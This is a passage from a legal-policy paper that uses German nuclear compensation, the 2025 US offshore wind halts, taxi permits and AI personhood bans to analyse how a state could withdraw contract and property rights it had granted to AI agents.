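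Issuing more licences to AIs would be a cheap way to end a monopoly, but it would not help a legislature that regretted letting AIs make contracts at all, because many more of them would then be doing so. Dilution removes a licence's scarcity value, while a state worried about AI wealth or misconduct wants fewer holders, or holders with narrower powers. Letting in human-run rivals instead would not add to the number of AI agents, but in Salib and Goldstein's game it would reduce what AIs gain from trade and so weaken their reason to stay peaceful.

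Quebec had already stopped creating new owners of this kind. Permits issued after 15 November 2000 lasted at most five years, and their holders could not sell them. Even the older owners' lawyers say these later permits are not property. A state that wants to cap the number of AI agents during a trial could copy those terms and also bar lenders from taking a registration as security. Firms would then probably invest less in agents, but fewer would be ruined if the trial ended.

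## Germany's nuclear phase-out

Quebec's Court of Appeal refused taxi owners more money partly because the government had gained nothing by abolishing their permits. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), on nuclear power stations that had to close early, but it still ordered compensation for part of what the government had withdrawn. The case is also a close precedent for a staged grant, because the German parliament widened an entitlement and cut it back within a year.

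### An entitlement that grew and shrank

German nuclear plants originally had no closing date. In 2001 the government and the power companies agreed on a phase-out, and a law of April 2002 gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years. A plant had to close when its allowance ran out, but a company could move unused allowance to a newer plant. The allowances totalled about 2,623 terawatt hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt hours each), or what one typical plant would produce in 262 years.

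One allowance went to the Mülheim-Kärlich plant, which had already closed for good. Its owner, RWE, received the allowance in return for dropping a lawsuit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrawing a licence application. RWE could use it only at other plants.

A new government wanted to keep nuclear power longer as a "bridging technology". On 28 October 2010 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted to grant the plants another 1,804 TWh of generation, enough to extend their lives by about twelve years on average. According to *Die Schlussrechnung*, a commentary in a German economics journal, the extension was eight or fourteen years depending on the plant, and the companies agreed to share the estimated proceeds equally with the federal government.

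The extension took effect in mid-December. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Five days later Germany's environment ministry announced a moratorium. By 6 August a new law had cancelled the whole extension and, for the first time, set closing dates. Eight plants immediately lost the right to produce electricity, and the rest were to close in steps by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023, after parliament gave them a few more months during an energy crisis.

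E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall sued. The fourth operator, EnBW, did not contest the shutdown, as World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* reports. The state of Baden-Württemberg owned 45% of EnBW.

Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, so the court had to decide whether it could sue. A company owned by the German state cannot rely on Germany's fundamental rights, because the state would be claiming rights against itself. The court made an exception for Vattenfall because it otherwise could not have challenged a statute. The court also repeated its usual view that companies have such rights because of the human beings behind them. An AI-run company with human shareholders would easily meet that test. An AI that owned property itself would have nobody behind it and would need an exception too.

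### Why closing the plants was not an expropriation

Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects property but lets parliament determine its "content and limits". The state must always compensate owners it expropriates. The companies argued that the 2011 law expropriated them.

The court found that the companies owned their plants, and that ownership included using them in the ways the law allowed. Because the electricity allowances determined how much use remained, they shared in the protection of the plants. The court did not treat the allowances as separate property, since companies could move them only between German nuclear plants and they were worthless without one. Nor did it treat an operating licence as property, because its holder cannot freely dispose of it and did not earn it through a substantial effort of its own.

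The American court in *American Pelagic* took a narrower view of what owning a fishing trawler includes. Under the German approach, a firm that had lawfully set up servers to run registered AI agents might argue that owning the servers included running the agents, even though the registrations were not property.

However, under German law the state expropriates property only if it takes it from the owner and acquires it for itself or someone else. Closing a plant transfers it to nobody, so it is not an expropriation even if the plant loses all its value. Earlier decisions had conflicted on this point. The court reasoned that parliament needs room to adjust the rules because constitutional protection now covers so many kinds of interest, including patents and social insurance claims. It added that when the state takes away property it does not want to acquire, the property is usually problematic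 in some way, as with illegally obtained goods.

An owner loses just as much when nobody else receives the plant, so the court required closer scrutiny of such laws. Parliament must weigh the owner's loss against the public benefit and consider whether the law is acceptable only with some compensation. On the court's reasoning, ending AI agents' power to make contracts would not be an expropriation, but moving their savings into the treasury would be.

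### Why the extension could go without payment

The court let parliament withdraw the extension without paying for the lost production, even though the extension was nearly twice as large as the production the plants had left from 2002. The court called the extension a "politically motivated grant". It did not make up for any earlier loss or reward any particular investment. It had also lasted only a few months, too short for the companies to have rebuilt their businesses around it. The companies had paid the government under a separate contract that accompanied the extension, but the court said any refund depended on that contract.

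The companies objected that parliament had judged the plants safe enough for twelve more years in the autumn, then changed its mind by the summer without learning anything new about them. The court accepted that Fukushima had probably revealed no new danger in German plants. It held that parliament could still change its mind about how much risk the public should bear, especially with a technology whose accidents are very unlikely but potentially catastrophic. It also warned that a change in public mood will often be too weak a reason for a sudden reversal that destroys protected investments.

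The court relied heavily on the danger to life and health, so its reasoning could be useful to a legislature that regretted an AI entitlement after a serious accident abroad. It would be less useful if voters had merely come to resent how much AIs owned.

### Why the 2002 allowances were different

The 2002 allowances compensated the companies after parliament ended their right to run their plants indefinitely. They were meant to let the companies recover their investments and make a reasonable profit. The government had also promised not to disturb the plants during their remaining operating time. The court held that parliament cannot cut short a transitional arrangement of this kind just because it now judges the risks differently. Parliament has to show that keeping the arrangement would seriously harm important public interests.

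Most plants could use up their 2002 allowances before the new closing dates. But Vattenfall would be left with about 46 TWh it could not produce, some 30% of its original allowance, and RWE with 36 to 42 TWh, or 5 to 6%. Vattenfall's shortfall came mainly from the early closure of its Krümmel plant after 27 years, and RWE's from the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance. Their competitors E.ON and EnBW had spare capacity. Vattenfall and RWE could have offered them the unused allowances, but with only two possible buyers they would have had to accept a low price.

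One argument for the government was that Krümmel had stood idle for long periods through its operators' own fault. The court replied that the 2002 law set no deadline for using the production allowances, so the operators had been free to take their time. No one had identified a specific safety fault that justified closing Krümmel so early. Letting both companies use their allowances would have placed little burden on the public, because the electricity they could no longer produce equalled about eight and a half years' output from one plant.

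The court weighed the broken promise and the unequal treatment together, so it is hard to tell whether either alone would have been enough. But under the judgment, the reason for a grant matters a great deal. A state that gave AI companies stage 2 rights as industrial policy could withdraw them fairly cheaply. Withdrawing the same rights would cost much more if the state had granted them to settle a lawsuit or to make up for closing an earlier programme.

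### Legitimate expectations

The companies also won a smaller claim for money they had spent, between the vote on the extension and the moratorium, on plants they then had to close early. E.ON and RWE gave examples, including the Biblis A plant, which they said would have closed in mid-2011 without the extension. The court held that parliament had encouraged such spending and that the companies did not have to expect a reversal within the same parliamentary term. Parliament therefore had to offer some compensation for investments that the reversal had made worthless, but not for the electricity those investments would have produced.

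The principle behind this is the protection of legitimate expectations, which means that a state must take account of people who reasonably relied on its laws or assurances. In this case the protection covered less than five months:

- **It began on 28 October 2010,** when the Bundestag voted. The governing parties had announced their plans a year earlier, but companies that invest before a vote do so at their own risk.
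- **It ended on 16 March 2011,** when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. The extension remained law until August, but nobody could reasonably rely on it any longer.

A government that plans to withdraw an entitlement can therefore limit what it owes by announcing the withdrawal early, but the announcement has to be official. The companies had known for months that critics thought the extension unconstitutional because it lacked the upper house's consent, and the court held that this knowledge did not weaken their claim.

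Other European courts apply similar ideas. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted a payment from the European Community for not selling milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, new rules denied him a quota because he had produced no milk in the year used to calculate quotas. The European Court of Justice ruled in his favour because the Community itself had encouraged him to stop.

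In *Pine Valley Developments v. Ireland* (1991), a company had relied on a planning permission when it bought land, but Ireland's supreme court later declared the permission invalid. The European Court of Human Rights treated the expectation of building there as part of the property, but found the loss justified. The owners won only their discrimination claim, because Ireland had passed a law that helped other holders of such permissions but not them.

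### Ten years to agree on a price

The 2011 law stayed in force, and the court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct it. Parliament could lengthen the lives of some plants, let companies sell unused allowances on fair terms, or pay compensation, which did not have to match the allowances' full value. In *Hendricks* (2016), a Bundesumweltministerium press release from the day of the judgment, environment minister Barbara Hendricks said that the companies' demands for billions were off the table.

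Parliament passed a compensation law in July 2018. It offered money for allowances still unused at the end of 2022, so the companies would not have known the amount until 2023. Legislators expected the compensation to cost in the upper hundreds of millions of euros, according to Vattenfall (2021).

Two years later, the Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) that the law had never taken effect. Parliament had provided that it would do so only if the European Commission either approved it under state subsidy rules or stated in binding form that it needed no approval. Commission officials had sent only an informal letter, but the environment ministry had announced that the law was in force.

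The court also objected to the compensation terms. To qualify for payment, Vattenfall and RWE would first have had to try seriously to sell their allowances. They could not know which offers the government would later consider reasonable, so they risked either accepting a bad price or getting nothing.

In March 2021 the government and all four companies reached a settlement. The government paid €33.22 for each megawatt hour of unusable allowance, according to the environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium) summary, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. E.ON agreed to buy 13 TWh from Vattenfall at €13.92 a megawatt hour, and the government paid Vattenfall the difference. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), sets out how the money was divided.

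| Company | Unused 2002 allowances (€ million) | Wasted investments (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| **Total** | **2,285.8** | **142.5** | **2,428.3** |

The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged in June. Only about 6% of the settlement money was for the reversal of the 2010 extension. Compensation for the cancelled 1,804 TWh at the settlement's price would have cost about €60 billion, although electricity that plants would have produced many years later is worth less today. E.ON said in 2016 that it had invested several hundred million euros because of the extension, and it received €42.5 million. EnBW received more, although it had not joined the constitutional case.

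The plants had been closing since 2011, so the dispute delayed payment without delaying the withdrawal. RWE (2021) welcomed a solution "after 10 years".

### Vattenfall's second route

Besides suing in the German courts, Vattenfall began an arbitration against Germany in May 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. It relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets an investor from one member country claim compensation from another member country. The arbitrators apply the treaty and not the country's constitution, so a state may have to pay compensation for a measure that is legal under its own constitution. E.ON and RWE could not use this route because they were German companies.

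Vattenfall alleged that Germany had expropriated it unlawfully, treated it unfairly, discriminated against it and broken obligations it had undertaken. It claimed €4.7 billion, according to *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, a case record from the UN agency UNCTAD. The settlement ended the case before any ruling on Germany's liability.

ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) describes the dispute as being about whether the owners of Germany's nuclear plants should receive compensation after a democratic decision to close them early, not about whether Germany should have nuclear plants. Vattenfall settled for about 30% of its claim. RWE, which had no treaty claim, received the same price per megawatt hour, so the arbitration does not seem to have won Vattenfall a better rate than RWE, though it may have raised the rate for both.

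Arbitration of this kind has since become much harder to pursue within the European Union. In 2018 Vattenfall's tribunal rejected Germany's argument that EU law prevented companies in one member state from bringing such claims against another state. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the opposite view in July 2023, according to the case summary *Mainstream Renewable Power Ltd and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*, and declared an arbitration by offshore wind investors inadmissible. The Constitutional Court declined to hear the investors' complaint in July 2025. Mealey's *Investors' $1.4B Euro ICSID Claim Ended After German Court Bars Intra-EU Claims* (2024) reports that two coal investors also gave up a €1.4 billion claim against the Netherlands after a German ruling against them.

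The United States has investment treaties with about forty countries. If an American state withdrew entitlements from AI-run companies, shareholders from those countries might be able to bring treaty claims that American shareholders could not. A no-property clause would help the state less against such claims, because arbitrators would look to the treaty's own definition of an investment. An AI that owned a business by itself would probably not qualify for protection, since these treaties generally protect citizens and companies.

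### The difference from American law

An American takings claim normally ends in either full compensation or nothing. German law allows outcomes in between. Parliament may limit property rights without paying as long as the burden is proportionate. If the burden is too heavy, parliament can soften it with exemptions, a transition period or, as a last resort, money. The payment can be less than the market price because it only has to make the burden proportionate.

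The remedies also differ. An American owner usually sues for compensation and leaves the regulation in place, while a German owner must challenge the law itself and cannot accept a disproportionate burden and ask for payment later. That is why the power companies won a court order to parliament in 2016 rather than money, and why the amount took another five years to settle.

German law protects owners less than American law in some cases and more in others. A German owner is not automatically entitled to compensation when a regulation makes land worthless, whereas an American owner usually is under *Lucas*. But the German companies recovered some of what they had spent relying on a statute that was less than a year old. American investors would normally have needed a contract to recover such spending, as the thrifts had in *Winstar*. The German court also required parliament to consider reliance,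 which American law generally requires only of agencies.

Suppose a state votes on 1 October to move its AI agents from stage 1 to stage 2, and a firm spends $2 million on servers for agents that can now hold assets. On 1 March the government announces that it will reverse the change. By then the firm can reuse or resell equipment worth $1.2 million. Under the German approach, the firm could expect a payment towards the other $800,000, but nothing for the profits it had hoped to make or for money it spent after 1 March. An American legislature could write the same rule into its statute. The cost would be easier to predict than if the state promised to cover all losses, because it could not exceed what firms had spent.

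Such a rule would reassure firms more than AIs. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI stays peaceful because of the trade it still expects, but the German court awarded nothing for the production the companies had expected from the extension.

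## Offshore wind permits halted in 2025

German power companies waited ten years for compensation while their plants closed. When the US government halted half-built offshore wind projects in 2025, the developers asked judges to let them keep building rather than award them money, and the judges agreed within weeks. Officials had some power to suspend the work, but they had to explain why they were reversing approvals after developers had spent billions of dollars relying on them.

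### Ten years of approvals and $5 billion

Revolution Wind is a 65-turbine wind farm about 15 miles off Rhode Island, led by the Danish energy company Ørsted. Its *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Stay Pending Review* (2025) sets out the project's history. The developer obtained a federal seabed lease in 2013 and submitted a construction plan in 2020 to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), the Interior Department agency that issues such leases. Twelve federal agencies took part in the review. Interior decided in August 2023 to approve the plan and sent its approval letter that November.

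The Defense Department took part throughout. It signed an agreement that obliges the company to cut back its turbines at once if the air defence command asks, and in return promised not to object to the project. When opponents challenged the approvals in court, government lawyers defended them, writing in May 2024 that a developer who had followed the rules "should be able to rely on its permits".

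By August 2025 the company had spent or committed about $5 billion. It had installed all the foundations and about 70% of the turbines, and the project was about 80% complete. Cancelling it would have meant paying contractors more than $1 billion extra.

### The first halt

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to stop issuing permits for new offshore wind projects until they had finished a review with no end date (National Wildlife Federation, *NY et al v Trump*, 2026). It also ordered a review of existing leases.

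In April, BOEM halted Empire Wind, off New York, the first project it stopped during construction. According to Canary Media's *Revolution Wind's stop-work order has been lifted. What happens next?*, the government lifted the Empire Wind order in May after a month of lobbying. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Five for Five* (2026) mentions a widely reported deal in which New York's governor agreed to support gas pipelines.

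On 22 August BOEM ordered Revolution Wind to stop work at sea until the agency had completed a review. Its acting director gave a three-sentence justification that mentioned concerns about national security and other uses of the sea but did not explain them. The company had received no warning or hearing, and BOEM did not accuse it of breaking any rule. The company estimated its losses at more than $2 million a day. It was also worried because few ships can lift the heaviest parts and the ones it had hired would soon leave for other jobs.

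Revolution Wind sued on 4 September. On 22 September Judge Royce Lamberth granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure while the case continues. He found that BOEM had cited no factual findings to justify an immediate halt, Ocean State Media reported. The government had argued in court that electromagnetic emissions from the project's cable were the danger, but BOEM's halt order had not given that reason. The government did not appeal the injunction.

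### Five projects on one day

On 22 December 2025 BOEM suspended Revolution Wind again, along with the four other large offshore wind projects under construction. The orders lasted 90 days, and BOEM could extend them. The Interior Department's *The Trump Administration Protects U.S. National Security by Pausing Offshore Wind Leases* (2025) cited new classified reports from the Defense Department. It also described the publicly known problem that moving blades and reflective towers can hide real targets from radar and create false ones. Operators can filter out some of this clutter, but the radar may then miss real targets.

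All five developers sued and won preliminary injunctions, from four judges appointed by Presidents Reagan, Trump and Biden. The table shows the number of days from each halt order until the government or a judge lifted it.

| Project | Share built | Halt | Days | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire Wind (first) | Just begun | 16 April to 19 May 2025 | 33 | The government |
| Revolution Wind (first) | 80% | 22 August to 22 September 2025 | 31 | Judge Lamberth |
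| Revolution Wind (second) | 87% | 22 December 2025 to 12 January 2026 | 21 | Judge Lamberth |
| Empire Wind (second) | 60% | 22 December 2025 to 15 January 2026 | 24 | Judge Nichols |
| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | Almost 70% | 22 December 2025 to 16 January 2026 | 25 | Judge Walker |
| Vineyard Wind 1 | 95% | 22 December 2025 to 27 January 2026 | 36 | Judge Murphy |
| Sunrise Wind | 45% | 22 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 | 42 | Judge Lamberth |

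Some of the difference comes from when each developer sued. Vineyard Wind did not sue until 15 January and won 12 days later. Even short halts were expensive. Revolution Wind's *Supplemental Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) put the cost of its second halt at $1.44 million a day or more, and by the company's estimates the two halts together cost over $90 million.

The pause on new approvals lasted much longer. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia challenged it in May 2025, and a federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down on 8 December, 322 days after the President signed the memorandum. Interior dropped its appeal the following June (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*). Companies still waiting for a permit could not point to a half-built wind farm as a reason for a judge to act quickly.

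### The government's case

The government had a better legal basis in December than in August. Interior's rules let BOEM suspend a lease when national security or defence requires it, and Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026) identifies this as the power BOEM used. A suspension is less drastic than a cancellation because the lease is extended to make up the lost time.

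Government lawyers argued that the statute gave BOEM broad discretion and that judges should defer almost completely on national security. They offered each judge a sealed Defense Department statement to read in private. They also argued that the developers stood to lose only money, which they could recover later by suing for breach of contract. This last argument was serious because American courts normally refuse an injunction when damages would repair the harm.

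Federal law also requires every offshore lease to let Interior suspend operations during a war or a declared national emergency, if the Secretary of Defense recommends it. The same law entitles the leaseholder to just compensation. President Trump had declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, but officials did not use this clause, which would have committed the government to pay.

### Why the judges blocked the orders

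All five rulings against the December orders rested only on the Administrative Procedure Act's rule against arbitrary or capricious decisions, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The judges did not decide whether the offshore leasing statute allowed the suspensions or whether BOEM had taken property without due process.

The government's explanation did not match its actions. It said the danger came from operating turbines, yet BOEM stopped construction and let finished turbines keep running, including 44 at Vineyard Wind. Judge Murphy called this distinction irrational. BOEM also waited about a month to act after the Defense Department briefed it, then sent nearly identical orders to five projects at very different stages and was unwilling to discuss ways to reduce the risk.

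In January, Judge Lamberth said the government had not explained why measures short of a complete stop would be inadequate (Michigan Public, 2026). He also suspected that security was a pretext. This concern grew because the Interior Secretary had criticised offshore wind in December for reasons unrelated to security, according to *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind* (Storrow, 2026).

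The developers argued that BOEM had ignored their reliance, but the judges objected mainly to BOEM's poor explanation for the halt. The money already spent seems to have mattered more to whether the harm was irreparable. The judges considered the daily losses together with the risk of losing ships or financing, which damages years later could not put right. The rulings are therefore good evidence that heavy investment can make a court act quickly, but weaker evidence that a court would protect that investment against a well-argued change of policy.

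Parties other than the permit holder can also rely on a permit. Connecticut and Rhode Island had planned their electricity supply around Revolution Wind, and the Rhode Island Attorney General argued in a complaint that BOEM had ignored the two states' reliance.

### What an agency must do when it changes its mind

The Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) that an agency ending a policy must weigh people's reliance on it. The agency may decide that the reliance deserves little weight, or that other concerns outweigh it. It must also consider milder options that the existing policy already allows, and a court will judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. Judge Lamberth's question about why BOEM had not done something short of a full stop fits this approach.

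Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency that changes its policy must know it is changing position and have good reasons, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself in more detail if people have relied on the old policy.

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) shows the limits of this protection. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency had suggested in guidance and at public meetings that they might not need long clinical trials. It then rejected their applications because they lacked strong evidence that the flavours helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. A federal appeals court thought the FDA had misled the companies.

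The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. It asked first whether the agency had changed its position, and then whether it had acknowledged the change, given good reasons and considered serious reliance on the old position. The companies' case mostly failed at the first step, because the FDA had never committed to accepting weaker evidence. The Court sent back one issue, whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans had affected the result.

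The wind developers passed the first step easily because BOEM had formally approved their plans. A firm that bought servers because an official praised AI agents at a conference would be more like the e-cigarette companies. If the official had registered the firm's agents and later suspended them, its position would be closer to Revolution Wind's.

### How a government can still end the permits

Congress has no such duty to weigh reliance, but it may have to pay if the permit comes with a contract, such as an offshore lease. Two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina when a 1990 law delayed their plans to explore there. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken the contracts and must return the money.

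The Administrative Procedure Act does not count the President as an agency, but it does cover the agencies whose officials carry out presidential orders. It does not cover state agencies, which are subject to their own states' versions of the act. Delaware's draft for AI-run companies would allow no judicial review under that state's version.

An agency can also try again with better reasons. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that the injunctions cover only the orders the judges saw, and that nobody knows whether a detailed assessment of each site would have changed the result. The government has since taken another route. On 9 October 2026 it asked a court to send Revolution Wind's approval back to Interior for a fresh review, according to WindAction's *Trump Administration asks court to let it re-evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*. It filed the request in a lawsuit by Green Oceans, a group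 opposed to the project, in which it had defended the same approval in 2024. It now argues that BOEM approved the project despite expecting major effects on fishing and other uses of the sea.

This request was pending in mid-October. By then the developer had installed the last turbine, and the wind farm had been sending power to the grid since March. It has since reached full capacity, according to Canary Media's *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational*. The injunctions were temporary, but they let the company finish a project that was 80% complete when it was first halted. An official who wants to withdraw the approval now has to justify shutting down a working power station that cost $6.2 billion. Delay can therefore strengthen the holder's position, because the holder keeps investing while the case goes on.

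Approvals were much easier to reopen for projects that had not started construction. In November 2025 a judge granted Interior's request to reconsider its approval of SouthCoast Wind, off Massachusetts. The town of Nantucket, which had sued to stop the project, supported the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Grants Trump Request to Review SouthCoast Wind Project* (2025). When the government made a similar request about New England Wind, it stressed that construction was neither active nor imminent, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *Trump administration requests remand of federal approval for another offshore wind farm* (2025). The builder in the zoning example was in a similar position before she started work.

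### Suspending registered AI agents

Suppose a federal agency ran the model scheme and suspended all 500 of its stage 2 agents after a classified report on fraud. A court that followed the wind rulings would want to know which agents the report concerned and why a lower contract limit would not be enough. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to put things right before withdrawing the licence, unless the holder broke the rules wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. That exception would clearly cover an agent that was emptying pensioners' accounts, but it might not cover the other 499.

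Firms running AI agents would probably find it harder to get an injunction than the wind developers did. A suspended agent keeps its software and assets and can resume where it stopped, so its owner would mostly lose money. The owner usually wouldn't risk losing access to a rare ship, as the wind developers did. The harm would be more serious if customers depended on the agent every day, for example if it ordered a hospital's supplies. Officials could avoid much of that harm by letting existing contracts run while blocking new ones.

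## What decided the outcomes, and how an AI entitlement could be withdrawn

No legislature has granted an AI an entitlement, so none has taken one back. The table therefore covers only the older entitlements. It separates payments that governments or owners were legally required to make from those they made without a legal duty.

| Entitlement | No-property clause | Sale and borrowing | Who lost | Payment the law required | Other payment | Time withdrawal took |
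|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston railway charter | No, but a reserved power to repeal | Owners could sell shares | Shareholders | For the track, not the charter | None known | Immediate |
| Roman peculium | Unnecessary, since the master owned the fund | Suppliers gave credit against it | Slaves and unpaid suppliers | None to the slave, some to creditors | Custom often protected savings | Immediate |
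| Grazing permits | Yes | Passed on with the ranch, and banks lent against them | Ranchers | Only for improvements such as fences | Some, when the military took land | Two years' notice in law, decades in Bundy's case |
| Sulphur dioxide allowances | Yes | Sold freely | Companies holding old allowances | None | None | About six years |
| Fishing permits and quota | Yes, for quota | Quota sold and accepted by lenders | Owner of the *Atlantic Star*, crab fishers | None | Disaster relief for crab fisheries | Immediate |
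| Radio licences | Yes | Sold with approval | Ligado, whose case continues | Undecided | About $10 billion to television stations | NextWave kept its licences after five years in court |
| New York taxi medallions | None at issue | Both | Late buyers and lenders | None | $65.7 million in grants and a loan guarantee | About four years |
| Quebec taxi permits | None at issue | Both | Permit owners | None, on the latest ruling | C$873 million | One year's notice |
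| German nuclear output | None at issue | Movable between plants | Mainly Vattenfall and RWE | Part of the loss, settled at €2.4 billion | None for the extension itself | Under eight months, then ten years to agree a price |
| US offshore wind approvals | None at issue | Sold with approval | Developers, for some weeks | None so far | None | Failed after 21 to 42 days |

### What the outcomes have in common

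The no-property clause mattered less than its wording suggests. American courts awarded nothing to companies whose fishing permits or quota lost value, but they also awarded nothing to taxi owners in Minneapolis and Chicago, who faced no such clause. Courts ordered compensation mainly when a government had made a specific promise about a change in the rules, as with the thrifts' accounting treatment, or had taken something the holder already owned, such as raisins. Germany's 2002 allowances were close to a promise because parliament had granted them as compensation.

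Debt and politics explain more of the other payments. New York taxi drivers owed hundreds of thousands of dollars each and went on hunger strike, but the city's grants came to only about 8% of the $800 million or more it had made from medallions. Governments also paid to save time, as the FCC did when it wanted television channels quickly. The owner of the *Atlantic Star*, a single company with powerful opponents, spent about $40 million and received nothing. Holders of sulphur dioxide allowances also received nothing, perhaps because power companies had been given most of their allowances free.

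Withdrawal was quick when it only required a change on paper. Congress stopped the *Atlantic Star* with a spending bill, but officials who wanted Bundy's cattle gone had to round them up in front of armed men. An AI registration is closer to the ship's fishing permit, since the state could cancel a digital key in seconds. The outcome also depended on who acted. Congress gave no reasons for stopping the ship, while an agency that stopped five wind farms lost in court because its reasons were poor.

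These cases probably make withdrawal look harder than it usually is, because permits that lapse without complaint leave almost no court records.

### Returning from stage 2 to stage 1

Suppose the model scheme has run for five years. The state has 2,000 agents at stage 2, each holding the maximum $1 million, and 6,000 firms each have one open contract with an agent. The legislature decides to return to stage 1, in which agents may make contracts worth up to $10,000 but may not hold assets. The agents hold $2 billion in total, and the open contracts are worth at most $60 million.

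The likely answers depend on whether the agents own their assets directly or are A-corps with human owners. No court has decided such a case, so these answers are predictions.

| Question | AI that owns its assets | Human-owned A-corp |
|---|---|---|
| Can the holder claim constitutional protection? | Doubtful | Yes |
| Can the state end future capacity without paying? | Very probably | Very probably |
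| Can the state keep the accumulated holdings? | Probably not, but the law is untested | Not without paying |
| Does the statute's wording help the state? | On future capacity | On future capacity |
| Whose reliance would carry weight? | Mainly counterparties' | Counterparties' and owners' |
| What procedure is due? | A vote for all agents, uncertain for one | A vote for all, a hearing for one removed for cause |

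### Whether an AI can be a "person"

A-corps would have little difficulty here. Courts have treated companies as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment since *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* recounts. Alexander and colleagues note that privately held companies have had freedom of religion since 2014, in addition to the free speech right recognised in *Citizens United*. The Administrative Procedure Act also lists corporations among the persons who may challenge a federal agency's actions.

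The position of an AI that owns property directly is much less clear. The Fifth Amendment's due process clause protects a "person", but its Takings Clause refers to "private property" without mentioning who owns it. An AI could argue that the money in its account is private property even if the AI is not a person. That argument would work better against the federal government than against a state, because the Takings Clause binds states only through the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects "any person".

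The nearest precedents concern animals. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to release two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, as persons unlawfully detained (Ehrett 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*). An appeals court refused, partly because it found that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. In 2022 the state's highest court rejected the same claim 5–2 for an elephant called Happy, and the dissenters relied on autonomy rather than species, according to Quartz (2026).

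The reasoning about duties would be weaker against a stage 2 agent, which owes its suppliers money and can be sued for it. Ehrett, who would prefer the law to treat AI as a tool, warns that the chimpanzees' defeat does not guarantee the same result for AI. But the agent has legal duties only because a statute lets it make contracts. A court could answer that the legislature may end the duties it created, and that neither creating nor ending them makes the agent a person under the Constitution.

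Recent scholars disagree about whether AI could qualify:

- *Beyond Personhood* (2025) states that AI is not a beneficiary of constitutional protections.
- *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the philosopher Christian List's doubt that AI systems can have rights of their own, but points to corporate rights as a reason the law might grant some anyway.
- Hoel and Aguirre argue that human-like rights require consciousness. They think that even a conscious AI of the present kind would be a poor fit for personhood, partly because such systems work as swarms.
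- Alexander and Simon rank property rights below fundamental rights such as continued existence, so their argument would protect an AI person from deletion much better than it would protect its $1 million.

So far, the constitutional claims have come from AI companies rather than AI systems. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old who had killed himself. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway did not accept the argument. OpenAI has also used a First Amendment defence in a similar case. The companies were resisting liability, so these cases offer little evidence about whether an AI could defend property of its own.

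State bans on AI personhood would not settle the matter either, because a state can define "person" in its own statutes but cannot decide what the word means in the federal Constitution. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* explains that the bans' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI as a person. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports an Idaho legislator's explanation that her state wanted to protect human rights and individual accountability. A Kentucky legislator announced a similar proposal in September (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and in June The Regulatory Review described the case as pending.

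### Who could bring the case

An AI might lose its right to sue at the same time as its right to own property. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, state law determines whether a party that is neither an individual nor a corporation can sue. A state that repealed its AI statute could therefore prevent AI agents from challenging the repeal in federal courts within the state.

Congress could solve this problem for federal claims. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued the government over naval sonar on behalf of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The federal appeals court for the western states dismissed the case because the statutes, including the Administrative Procedure Act, let only a "person" sue and did not count animals as persons. But it saw nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from authorising suits in an animal's name, as the law already does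 for companies, trusts and ships. The Administrative Procedure Act's definition of "person" does not include AI systems either.

If the state kept the model statute's custodian in place during stage 2, the custodian would be the obvious plaintiff. Unpaid suppliers could also sue in their own names. A judge would probably welcome either plaintiff, because the case could then go ahead without a ruling on whether an AI is a person. A legislature that left out a custodian to make withdrawal easier would gain less than it hoped, since the suppliers could still sue.

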